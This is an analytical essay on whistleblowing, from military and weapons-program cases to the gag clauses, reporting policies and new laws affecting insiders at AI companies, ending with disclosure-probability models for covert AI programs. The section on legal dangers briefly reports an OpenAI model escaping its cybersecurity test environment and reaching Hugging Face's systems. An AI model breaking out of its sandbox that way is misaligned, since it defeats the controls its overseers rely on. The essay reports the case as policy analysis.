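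Two military cases illustrate this kind of retaliation. Sergeant Samuel Provance told his superiors, and then reporters, that military intelligence officers had directed the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The Army revoked his security clearance and demoted him. Provance, a trained intelligence and computer specialist, said he was left picking up trash and standing guard. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Amerine told Congress that the government's system for recovering hostages was dysfunctional. The Army then suspended his clearance, according to POGO's *Caught Between Conscience and Career*, a guide for government whistleblowers.

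The largest review of reprisal complaints in the intelligence agencies was never published, but The Daily Beast described its findings in 2018 from internal memoranda. The table lists those findings alongside a 2020 GAO review and the latest figures from the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community.

| Source | Period | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Daily Beast | 2010–2016 | 190 reprisal complaints at six agencies | 61 investigated; 57 unsubstantiated and one upheld |
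| GAO | October 2016–September 2018 | 5,794 complaints of all kinds to six inspectors general | 960 investigations |
| Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community | October 2025–March 2026 | Six completed reprisal investigations | Five unsubstantiated and one partly upheld |

The one complaint that succeeded between 2010 and 2016 took 742 days. Two thirds of the others never led to an investigation, so the low success rate doesn't prove that the complaints lacked merit, though many may have been weak. The inspectors who did the review also found that agencies had no clear standard of proof. Inspectors general gained little from reprisal cases, because agencies judged their offices mainly by how much money they saved, and a successful whistleblower could cost the government back pay.

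One of the six inspectors on the review was suing the CIA for reprisal. When the acting head of the office learned of this in 2017, he removed the inspector and stopped the project. Some former officials thought the lawsuit was a pretext for suppressing unfavorable findings. The inspector's conflict of interest is a good reason to be cautious about the review's conclusions, but less so about its counts, which came from the agencies.

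Delay can also block an appeal. The inspector who was suing could not ask for an outside panel until the CIA had decided his complaint. He had waited 630 days for that decision, although the directive endorsed a limit of 240. Four of the six reprisal cases completed in the latest period have case numbers from 2023, which suggests that they took two years or more. Another 28 requests for outside panels were still under evaluation.

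The panels can work, as they did for an NSA employee who complained that the agency's inspector general had retaliated against him for disclosing wasteful spending on conferences. The panel supported him, and the inspector general lost his post, according to Government Executive's *Intel Community Watchdog Reports Steady Rise in Whistleblower Activity* (2017). But the case was unusual, and an employee of a whistleblower group, whose father is a former official, told The Daily Beast that the case turned other inspectors general against the system.

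*What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that intelligence staff are learning from a recent campaign of firings and clearance revocations that silence is the only way to keep their jobs. This is plausible, since employees can learn to keep quiet by seeing what happens to others, but no survey like the MSPB's shows how many have drawn this lesson.

### Leaving without telling anyone

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the secret American-led program that built the first atomic bombs, because he feared Germany would build one first. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up their effort, he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to help the Soviet Union. The authorities let him leave on condition that he not tell his colleagues why, and the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

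Rotblat believed in the mission because of a particular purpose, and he left when that purpose disappeared. Most of his colleagues stayed. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that some wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. A mission can outlast its original justification because people find new reasons to continue or let someone else decide.

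He was not a whistleblower under Near and Miceli's definition, because he disclosed nothing. It is also unclear what wrongdoing he could have reported, since no law or treaty forbade the project. Because he stayed silent, his departure could not encourage others to object.

### Going to the press

Mordechai Vanunu and Vil Mirzayanov told journalists about their own governments' weapons programs. Neither had an obvious authority at home to report to that was both independent of the program and able to stop it.

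Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona. Before leaving in 1985, he secretly took about 60 photographs there, and in 1986 he gave them to the London *Sunday Times*. The newspaper had nuclear experts question him and study the pictures, which helped convince it that his account was true. Israeli agents lured him to Rome, kidnapped him and took him to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

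Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed the nerve agents now known as Novichok. His job was to check whether chemical traces around the institute could reveal its work to foreign spies, so he knew more about the program than most of his colleagues. He first wrote about the program in a newspaper in 1991, and the institute dismissed him. In 1992 he and another chemist reported in a fuller account that Russia was still developing new chemical weapons while it negotiated a treaty to ban them. The authorities arrested him for revealing state secrets but dropped the case in 1994, after protests in Russia and abroad.

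The cases of Vanunu and Mirzayanov fit two patterns found in ordinary workplaces. Both men had unusually good access to evidence, Vanunu through his camera and Mirzayanov through a job that crossed compartments. Both made their main disclosures after they had left, when their employers could no longer fire them. But each still faced prison, so having less to lose can't fully explain why they spoke and their colleagues did not. Their different outcomes also suggest that the risk depends heavily on the country and the political situation at the time.

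### Trying internal channels first

Thomas Drake, a senior executive at the NSA, first raised concerns about waste and illegal surveillance with his superiors, inspectors general and congressional investigators. In 2005 and 2006 he gave a *Baltimore Sun* reporter information about cost overruns and other problems with an NSA surveillance program. He says none of it was classified. The FBI raided his home, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act of 1917. He faced up to 35 years in prison. The government dropped those charges in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for misusing a government computer.

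By then he had lost his job, his clearance and his savings, according to CQ Researcher's *Whistleblowers* (2014), and he later worked in an Apple store. The Espionage Act has no exception for whistleblowers, and prosecutors have persuaded courts to exclude evidence about a leaker's intentions or the public value of a leak. Protection from reprisal would not have helped him much either because, as POGO explains, federal whistleblower law covers employment decisions and doesn't prevent criminal prosecution.

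Like most external reporters in ordinary workplaces, Drake complained internally before going to an outsider. Richard Barlow, a former CIA and Pentagon analyst whose own career collapsed after he spoke up, suggested that the NSA's warrantless wiretapping might never have reached the newspapers if its employees had had a reliable way to tell Congress and lawmakers had been more receptive. Drake's experience is consistent with that idea, but it can't show how many people with the same doubts gave up after their first complaint.

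### A secret that thousands kept

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and the treaty took effect in 1975. At about the same time, the government greatly expanded its biological weapons program, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

Foreign governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons program. After anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the United States publicly questioned the Soviet explanation that the victims had eaten contaminated meat. But outsiders did not learn the program's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, nearly 15 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Ken Alibek,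 Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account and added to it.

Several of the predictors discussed earlier could explain the silence. Cover stories and compartments kept many workers from understanding what they were part of, which is consistent with both defectors having held senior posts. Many who did understand thought the work was necessary. Alibek recalled believing that the Americans had their own secret program until he visited former American weapons sites in late 1991. Staff also lived under a government that controlled the press, restricted travel and severely punished disclosures. Because all these conditions were present together, the case can't show which mattered most, or whether a program of the same size could stay secret for as long in a country with a free press.

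### Why the cases can't give a rate

We know about these programs because someone disclosed them or a government later acknowledged them. Programs whose staff all kept silent may still be secret. Suppose governments ran 40 illegal secret programs. Insiders exposed eight, historians later found four in archives, and 28 remain unknown. A historian who studied the 12 known programs would find that insiders had exposed two thirds of them, although insiders had exposed only one fifth of all 40.

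Secrecy also hides reports that worked. If an inspector general persuades an agency to stop an unlawful operation, the complaint and its result may both stay classified for decades. An employee like Drake, whose internal complaints fail and who then goes to a reporter, is much more likely to become famous. The public cases therefore probably make internal channels look worse than they are, and they are almost no help in estimating how often staff use those channels.

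The number of observers is hard to establish, even for a program that is now well known. Dividing the two famous Soviet defectors by the tens of thousands who worked in the program would not give a reporting rate, because many of those workers did not know they were making weapons. Some who knew may also have objected to a superior or asked for a transfer without leaving a record. Rotblat's reasons for leaving Los Alamos became widely known largely because he wrote about them 40 years later.

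## What insiders at AI companies face today

An engineer at an AI company who criticizes a product launch risks her job and her stock, but she doesn't risk an espionage charge as an intelligence analyst might. Her contract may still restrict what she says about the company for the rest of her life, and the harm she fears may be legal. The evidence on how insiders at AI companies behave comes mostly from interviews, contracts, company policies and individual disputes, and none of these sources can be used to calculate how often they report concerns.

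### OpenAI's contracts in 2024

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. His refusal put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That was about seven times the average total cost that Kenny and colleagues found among whistleblowers who had lost their position. Most whistleblowers risk future pay, but Kokotajlo also risked pay he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after media coverage.

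That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking about the risks they saw. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

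In July 2024 insiders said OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports, and it published its whistleblowing policy that October.

### What insiders know and expect

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Some suspected a report would achieve nothing or that the channel was a trap. A former insider said managers automatically learned who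 had taken training on internal reporting, so even finding out how to report could attract attention.

These answers express both futility and fear, as do answers to surveys in other workplaces, and shunning was also the most common reprisal in the federal data. But AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or how it found them. In *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 post about its campaign for companies to publish their policies, AIWI says that every insider it had spoken to supported publication. Such complete agreement suggests that these insiders aren't typical. People willing to talk to a whistleblower organization are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the interviews show that these fears exist but not how common they are.

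AIWI has also designed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Any employee of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI, xAI or Meta can take part. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. Every answer is optional, including the employer's name. To exclude outsiders, AIWI relies on its recruitment methods and on questions that only insiders could answer. It promises a report but won't rank companies.

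Because people choose whether to take part, the survey can't be used to estimate how many AI employees have seen something wrong or how many of those reported it. It could still show what people who stayed silent describe as obstacles, though the most cautious may not answer. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, but it also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey.

### Dissent over Google's military contracts

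Much of the open dissent at AI companies in 2026 concerned work for the military. Fortune (2026) reported in May that more than 600 Google employees had signed a letter opposing a deal with the Pentagon, and that 98% of Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind had backed a bid to unionize. That percentage excludes staff who hadn't joined the union.

Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned over the deal after what he said were months of urging stronger limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Kanchwala, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, also resigned over military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Turner's account fits the research on perceived efficacy, since he left after his internal objections had failed. Unlike Joseph Rotblat, both explained their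 resignations publicly.

But the dispute is a poor guide to whistleblowing. The deal was already public, so the people who signed or resigned mainly disclosed their own objections. An employee who reveals a hidden danger has to prove it exists, may breach her duty of confidentiality, and can't rely on 600 colleagues to join her on the same day.

### The lifetime clause at DeepMind

After two researchers resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts for a lifelong ban on criticizing the company, according to *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Many had accepted the clause as a condition of employment. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined a discussion group about the clause and that some compared it to George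 Orwell's *1984*. One told the *Washington Post* that the public often learns about harms from AI only when employees speak.

Researchers petitioned managers to remove the clause. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, Google told the *Post* that it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left, and that it had always encouraged "an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". The company has dropped the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones.

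Courts might not enforce the clause against a serious warning. British law voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can concern a crime or a danger to someone's health or safety. But the law sets stricter conditions for going to the public than for going to a regulator, and a researcher who wants to describe a speculative risk can't be sure she meets them. If she is wrong, she faces one of the world's richest companies in court. The clause can therefore keep people quiet even if Google never uses it, and one employee told the *Post* that its purpose was intimidation.

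### What the companies' policies cover

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked companies about their whistleblowing policies in late 2025. Four answered in detail, and the Chinese company Z.ai declined.

| Question | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | No | No, but planned to share more | Code of conduct is public; other policies are internal |
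| Which concerns does it cover? | Lawbreaking, breaches of the company's safety framework, other credible safety concerns, and pressure to suppress concerns | Lawbreaking only | The same as OpenAI, plus misleading statements about AI | The same as Anthropic |
| Can people report anonymously? | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but with no specified technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection |
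| Does it protect reports to outsiders? | Broadly | Only to a competent regulator | Broadly | Broadly |

All four also said that the staff who handle reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. These are the companies' own descriptions, and Brown's survey suggests that a strong written policy doesn't guarantee good treatment. But an xAI employee with evidence of a grave, lawful danger wouldn't even have assurance that the policy applied to her.

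AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels*, an outside review of seven companies' public information, also found wide variation in scope, protection from retaliation and the independence of reviews. When AIWI rated six companies on transparency, only OpenAI had published its policy, and none had published results such as the number of reports it resolved. Transformer reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its policy too. Without published results, employees may stay pessimistic even at a company that handles reports well.

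AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, had sent the organization a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

Staff whose job is to look for danger also need access and independence. In August 2026 Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes concern that the team would lose access to information, independence and the ability to detect threats. If this happens, the team won't be able to report dangers it can no longer see.

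### Two procedures at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, has separate procedures for misconduct and for safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, or endangering people in the workplace. A safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's AI could harm customers, other people or society, even if no one has broken a rule.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
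|---|---|---|
| Question to answer | Did someone break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide, with enough information? |
| Process | Investigators gather documents and interview people | The compliance team consults experts and may alert senior leaders or the board's safety committee |
| Formal investigation | Yes | No |
| Stated timing | Acknowledgment within two business days and an update within 30 days | Notice when the review ends, with no deadline |

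The difference is defensible because experts often disagree about AI risks, and an investigator can't establish a violation if no rule exists. But if an engineer believes that OpenAI's leaders knew about a serious risk and launched a product anyway, the review might only confirm that the right people made the decision, which is what worried her. The policy also asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. This may settle minor disputes, but it could encourage people who believe in the company's mission to excuse a dangerous choice by leaders they trust.

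OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as deliberately isolating someone. This ban covers some of the penalties AIWI's interviewees expected. However, the company's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and an employee may find it hard to prove that a poor appraisal was dishonest.

OpenAI staff can go to government authorities, including Congress, without telling the company first, but OpenAI lists unauthorized leaks to the media as misconduct. The Future of Life Institute had asked OpenAI whether it protected outside disclosures, with accredited journalists among the examples. OpenAI answered that it broadly did, but its explanation mentioned only government agencies. In an appendix for the European Union, OpenAI acknowledges that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited cases, such as when the danger is imminent or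 the authorities have failed to act.

Transformer criticized the earlier version of OpenAI's policy for offering few specific guarantees and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The compliance team now manages the anonymous line and reviews safety concerns. Whether it acts more independently than the legal team depends on how much its staff can safely say to OpenAI's leaders, and readers can't learn that from the policy.

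### Disputed dismissals

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She denies discriminating against him. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that this uncertainty serves as a warning to everyone still at the company.

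The timing makes retaliation plausible but doesn't establish it, because an employee who has raised a concern can also commit misconduct. Koch, one of the three writers, runs a group that campaigns for whistleblowers. But the writers are right that the dismissal can affect colleagues whether or not it was retaliation. An engineer deciding whether to object to the next launch can't see the personnel file and may conclude that objecting is dangerous.

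AIWI also cites a lawsuit alleging that Google fired an employee for speaking up about research misconduct. Google tried to have the claim thrown out and later settled. The settlement doesn't show who was right, since both sides may settle to avoid a trial.

### When the danger is legal

Many of the dangers that AI insiders fear do not involve breaking the law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether American law would have protected her. The federal statute that covers warnings of danger applies only to government employees, and most state laws protect only people who report legal violations.

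She would also have had little evidence before the escape, when she could have offered only a forecast that colleagues might have disputed. Afterward the company had records of what happened, so her report would have been more credible, but it would have come too late to prevent the escape.

In a reply to a reader of *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI explained that reporting a breach of a company's own safety policy is unprotected unless the company gives employees rights they can enforce in court. New laws have started to change this by making some safety promises binding.

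| Measure | Status | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reports of catastrophic danger or of violations of the law itself |
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties starting in stages | Reports of breaches of the Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 | Reports of lawbreaking or of a "substantial and specific" danger |
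| Amendment to the US defense bill | Proposed in June 2026 | Nearly the same reports, with contractors covered as well |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who reports that her company ignored its framework may now be reporting a violation of law. If there is no violation, the law protects her report only if the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A researcher's warning that a model could help criminals shut down a hospital's computers, killing 20 people and causing $100 million in damage, would not meet either threshold.

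The law also leaves out many employees. Its special protections cover people whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who overhears that a test was falsified may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says late amendments narrowed eligibility. Transformer notes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, defined employees more broadly and had a lower threshold for protected information.

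In Europe, the Whistleblower Directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the EU launched a secure online tool for such reports in November 2025. Protection again depends on a breach, but the Act requires companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to do that can itself be a breach.

The main American proposal is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced. Senator Chuck Grassley's office argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI workers from going to the government, and 22 groups wrote in support of the bill. It would protect a worker who reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Whistleblowers who suffered retaliation could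 get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

This standard would probably protect the researcher worried about the hospital, but it may not cover the most unusual risks. When federal employees invoke it, courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could come and how bad it would be. A small chance of disaster in ten years scores low on the first two, as it does on Jones's measures of moral intensity. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that emerging risks such as AI persuasion might not clearly count as threats to public health.

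The bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced and had not moved by June 2026. Grassley and his Democratic colleague Chris Coons then proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By mid-October the Senate's version had passed only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), so the amendment was still a proposal. The draft Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan measure, also contains whistleblower protections.

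Even if Congress passes the Senate bill, its protections may not give the DeepMind researchers what they are asking for. The researchers want to discuss risks with the public, but according to LegisLetter, the bill covers warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or a worker's own boss.

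## Whether insiders would report a covert AI program

A covert AI program is AI development hidden from the public and from foreign governments, possibly in breach of an international agreement. Several researchers who study enforcement of such agreements count on insiders to expose cheating. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten ways to detect banned AI training or data centers. One is to encourage whistleblowers, who they say "could provide valuable information not detectable through external means".

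Later proposals also rely on whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programs as highly feasible within a year. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying limits on AI research and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be best at finding covert projects.

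Outsiders looking for physical evidence can miss such projects. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), they can't fully rule out a hidden data center, even one as powerful as 100,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip. Research can also need very little hardware. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that developers created about half of the new methods behind two well-known AI models with less computing power than eight H100s provide.

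The proposals make two main assumptions about insiders. One is that large groups struggle to keep secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases detection through insiders on "the difficulty of having large groups of people collude without disclosures or leaks". The other is that some insiders share the fears behind the treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, states that people involved in secret violations "may themselves be concerned about the danger". Baker and colleagues are more cautious, saying that success "depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices". They doubt that incentives would overcome a determined effort to divide up information and choose loyal staff.

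Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. A fifth of the cases came from intelligence. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, often alongside others. But Beri and Baker acknowledge that everyone in the sample had reported successfully, so the cases can't show how likely an insider is to report.

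### The argument that someone would report

Suppose a government signs a treaty that bans training more capable AI, then sets up a secret program to do exactly that. Its leaders tell the staff that a rival country is cheating and that the nation's survival depends on winning. Nobody in the program has the job of receiving complaints, and anyone who reveals it faces years in prison. The argument that someone would report it anyway has six premises:

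1. Enough people know what the program is doing.
2. Some of them judge it wrong.
3. Some feel responsible for reporting it.
4. Some expect a report to work.
5. They can reach a recipient who is able to act.
6. Some will accept the cost.

All six can be true without anyone reporting, because the same person has to judge the program wrong, feel responsible for reporting it, expect reporting to work and accept the personal consequences. If 200 people know about the program and each condition independently applies to half of them, about 12 people meet all four. But the conditions may not be independent. The engineers who object most may be junior staff who expect nobody to believe them, and the senior scientists whom outsiders would believe may approve of the program.

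### Who would know

Large AI projects involve many people. Companies listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues. These lists leave out people such as builders and chip suppliers, who might notice an undeclared data center.

The contributor lists are good evidence about open commercial projects but weaker evidence about secret ones. A government could do without many of the contributors and keep others from learning the program's purpose. Scher and colleagues quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated that there are fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model.

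An AI researcher is probably less likely to mistake her work for something harmless than a worker building tanks for a plant that secretly makes weapons. But she may not know that her work breaks the treaty, because that can depend on what her government has told inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately check their employer's declarations against what they know.

Automation could further reduce the number of people who know about a covert program. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any such treaty takes effect. Humans might still lead the program and maintain its data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing engineering work could be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it would then know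 about the violation. Enough people would therefore probably know about a program the size of a leading AI company's, but this is doubtful for a small, heavily automated one.

### Who would object and feel responsible

A treaty should make it easier for insiders to judge the program wrong. In ordinary workplaces, people tend to be less tolerant of an act when there is wide agreement that it is wrong. A signed ban would also let insiders judge the program by whether it breaches the treaty, which documents can prove, rather than by a disputed forecast of disaster.

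But the ban would also change who works on the program. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut total effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level. People who think the work is wrong would be the first to refuse, so those who remained would be unusually willing to do it. The program's leaders could also persuade doubters that the other side is cheating, as Soviet biological weapons staff believed about the United States. There is fairly strong evidence that people report more readily when they consider a wrong serious, but this selection and persuasion may remove much of that effect.

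Evidence that feeling responsible leads to reporting is weaker, since most of it comes from people who were asked after they had reported or stayed silent. Secrecy probably reduces this feeling more, because staff can't easily check whether someone with wider access has approved the program or whether colleagues object.

### Where a report could go and whether it would work

In most workplaces, people tell a supervisor first and go outside only if that fails. In a covert program, an engineer who tells her supervisor that the work violates the treaty has identified herself as a security risk before reaching anyone who could stop it. Managers can then cut off her access and watch her, which may prevent her from reporting outside. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers made their first report to an outsider, and over 80% made their last report to one, but people whose organizations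 silenced them after an internal complaint would be unlikely to appear in a sample drawn from a public list.

An insider with no official outside body to report to could go to a journalist or a foreign government, but her own government might call the latter treason. Scher and colleagues point out that the agreements under which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites don't protect informants from their own governments. The assumption that such a body exists is therefore weak today, but a treaty could change that.

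Insiders might or might not expect a report to succeed. A rival government would have a much stronger reason to act on a tip than a manager has to act on a complaint about waste. An insider also wouldn't need to prove much, because a building's location might be enough to direct satellites or inspectors to it.

But inspectors might not get in. Under the draft treaty, a surprise inspection needs the consensus of an executive council, and both the accused country and the country requesting the inspection must approve the inspectors. A country with a seat on the council might be able to block the visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to short-notice inspections that the inspected country can't refuse, but Scher notes that no country has ever used it. An insider who knew this might reasonably expect her report to have no effect, and surveys suggest that such doubts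 keep many people who witness wrongdoing from reporting it.

### Who would accept the cost

The best evidence on how the risk of punishment affects reporting comes from workers who complained more about safety when unemployment benefits made losing a job less harmful. The threat of prison should therefore keep many more people silent than the threat of losing a job. This evidence is fairly strong, and it is more relevant to a secret program, where the penalties are harsher and may also fall on relatives.

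Some people still come forward despite very serious personal risks. Nuclear and chemical weapons insiders have told journalists about their governments' programs, and four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample received death threats. These cases don't show how many people would take such risks.

### The best case on each side

Disclosure is most likely in a large program that lasts for years, where a thousand people know it breaks the treaty and many of them entered the field worried about dangerous AI. It also becomes more likely if something makes the leaders' justification hard to believe, such as an accident or proof that the rival country isn't cheating, and if staff can travel and a foreign authority has promised to protect anyone who comes forward. Even if most insiders stayed silent, one credible report might be enough to expose the program.

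Insiders are most likely to stay silent if the program consists of 50 carefully chosen people and a great deal of automated research, and those people believe they are preventing a hostile country from gaining a decisive advantage. In this scenario, anyone with doubts leaves quietly, as Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, or raises them with a supervisor and loses access. In Beri and Baker's sample, most whistleblowers first reported wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, but ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years. If the program needs only a year or two, even a prompt report might come too late.

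### A simple model of disclosure

A formula shows how much depends on the number of people who know:

P = 1 − (1 − wp)ᴺ

P is the probability that at least one person discloses the program. N is the number who know about it, w is the share of them who judge it wrong, and p is the probability that someone who judges it wrong discloses it to outsiders. The probability p combines the last four premises.

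The model is only an illustration. We assume that half of the people who know about the program judge it wrong (w = 0.5). We borrow p from a 2010 survey by the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, in which 0.6% of federal employees who had seen wrongdoing told the news media (p = 0.006). Each person who knows about the program then has a 0.3% chance of disclosing it. The table also shows the results if p is ten times lower or higher.

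| People who know | p = 0.0006 | p = 0.006 | p = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 14% | 78% |
| 200 | 6% | 45% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Over 99% |

If each insider has a 0.006 probability of reporting, disclosure is unlikely in a group of 50 but almost certain in a group of 1,000. The main attraction of relying on whistleblowers is that a large program can be exposed even when each insider is very unlikely to report it.

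However, the formula assumes that people decide independently, and staff who hear the same speeches and share the same fears do not. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone accepts the leaders' justification and nobody reports. Otherwise, p doubles to 0.012, which keeps the average chance that an objector goes outside the same. The probability of disclosure then falls from 45% to 35% for a group of 200, and from 95% to just under 50% for a group of 1,000. It can't exceed 50% however large the group becomes, because there is always a 50% chance that the shared belief keeps everyone silent.

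### Why p is a placeholder

The 0.6% figure represents fewer than 30 people, and in 1992 the share was 0.2%. Using the 1992 figure would lower the result for 200 people from 45% to 18%.

The survey of federal employees covered a very different setting. Most of the employees had seen waste, which is rarely worth taking to a newspaper, and they could tell a supervisor or an inspector general instead. An insider who believed that a program endangered humanity and had no internal channel might be more willing to go outside. But few of the federal employees risked prison by talking to a reporter, and the survey did not include the CIA. Even if an insider told a journalist, the journalist might not believe the story or publish it.

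The survey asked about only the previous 12 months, but a program might run for longer. If each person made an independent decision every year, the probability of disclosure for a group of 50 would rise from 14% to 53% over five years. The true increase would probably be smaller, because people who have stayed silent for a year may be less likely to report later. We don't know whether 0.006 is too high or too low for a covert AI program, and the table shows that an error in either direction could reverse the conclusion.

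### Grimes's model of conspiracies

The physicist David Robert Grimes built a similar model to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, included accidental leaks as well as deliberate ones and assumed that a single leak would expose a conspiracy. If the number of people involved stays constant, the probability of exposure within t years is:

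L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

Here p is the chance that one person leaks in a year, and the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N people does. Grimes estimated p from three scandals by assuming that each had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came to light.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
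|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment for syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes concluded that large conspiracies soon fail. With the lowest estimate of p, the yearly chance that any one member exposes the secret, a group can have no more than about 1,250 members if it wants to keep its risk of exposure below 5% for ten years. But the estimates of p vary too widely to settle the question for a covert AI program. For 1,000 people over five years, the formula gives a 2% chance of exposure with the lowest estimate and 66% with the highest.

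Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed an error in the results for groups whose size changes. The original formula implied that the total probability of exposure could fall as members died, which is impossible because exposure cannot be undone. The results for groups of constant size did not change. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses the corrected formula.

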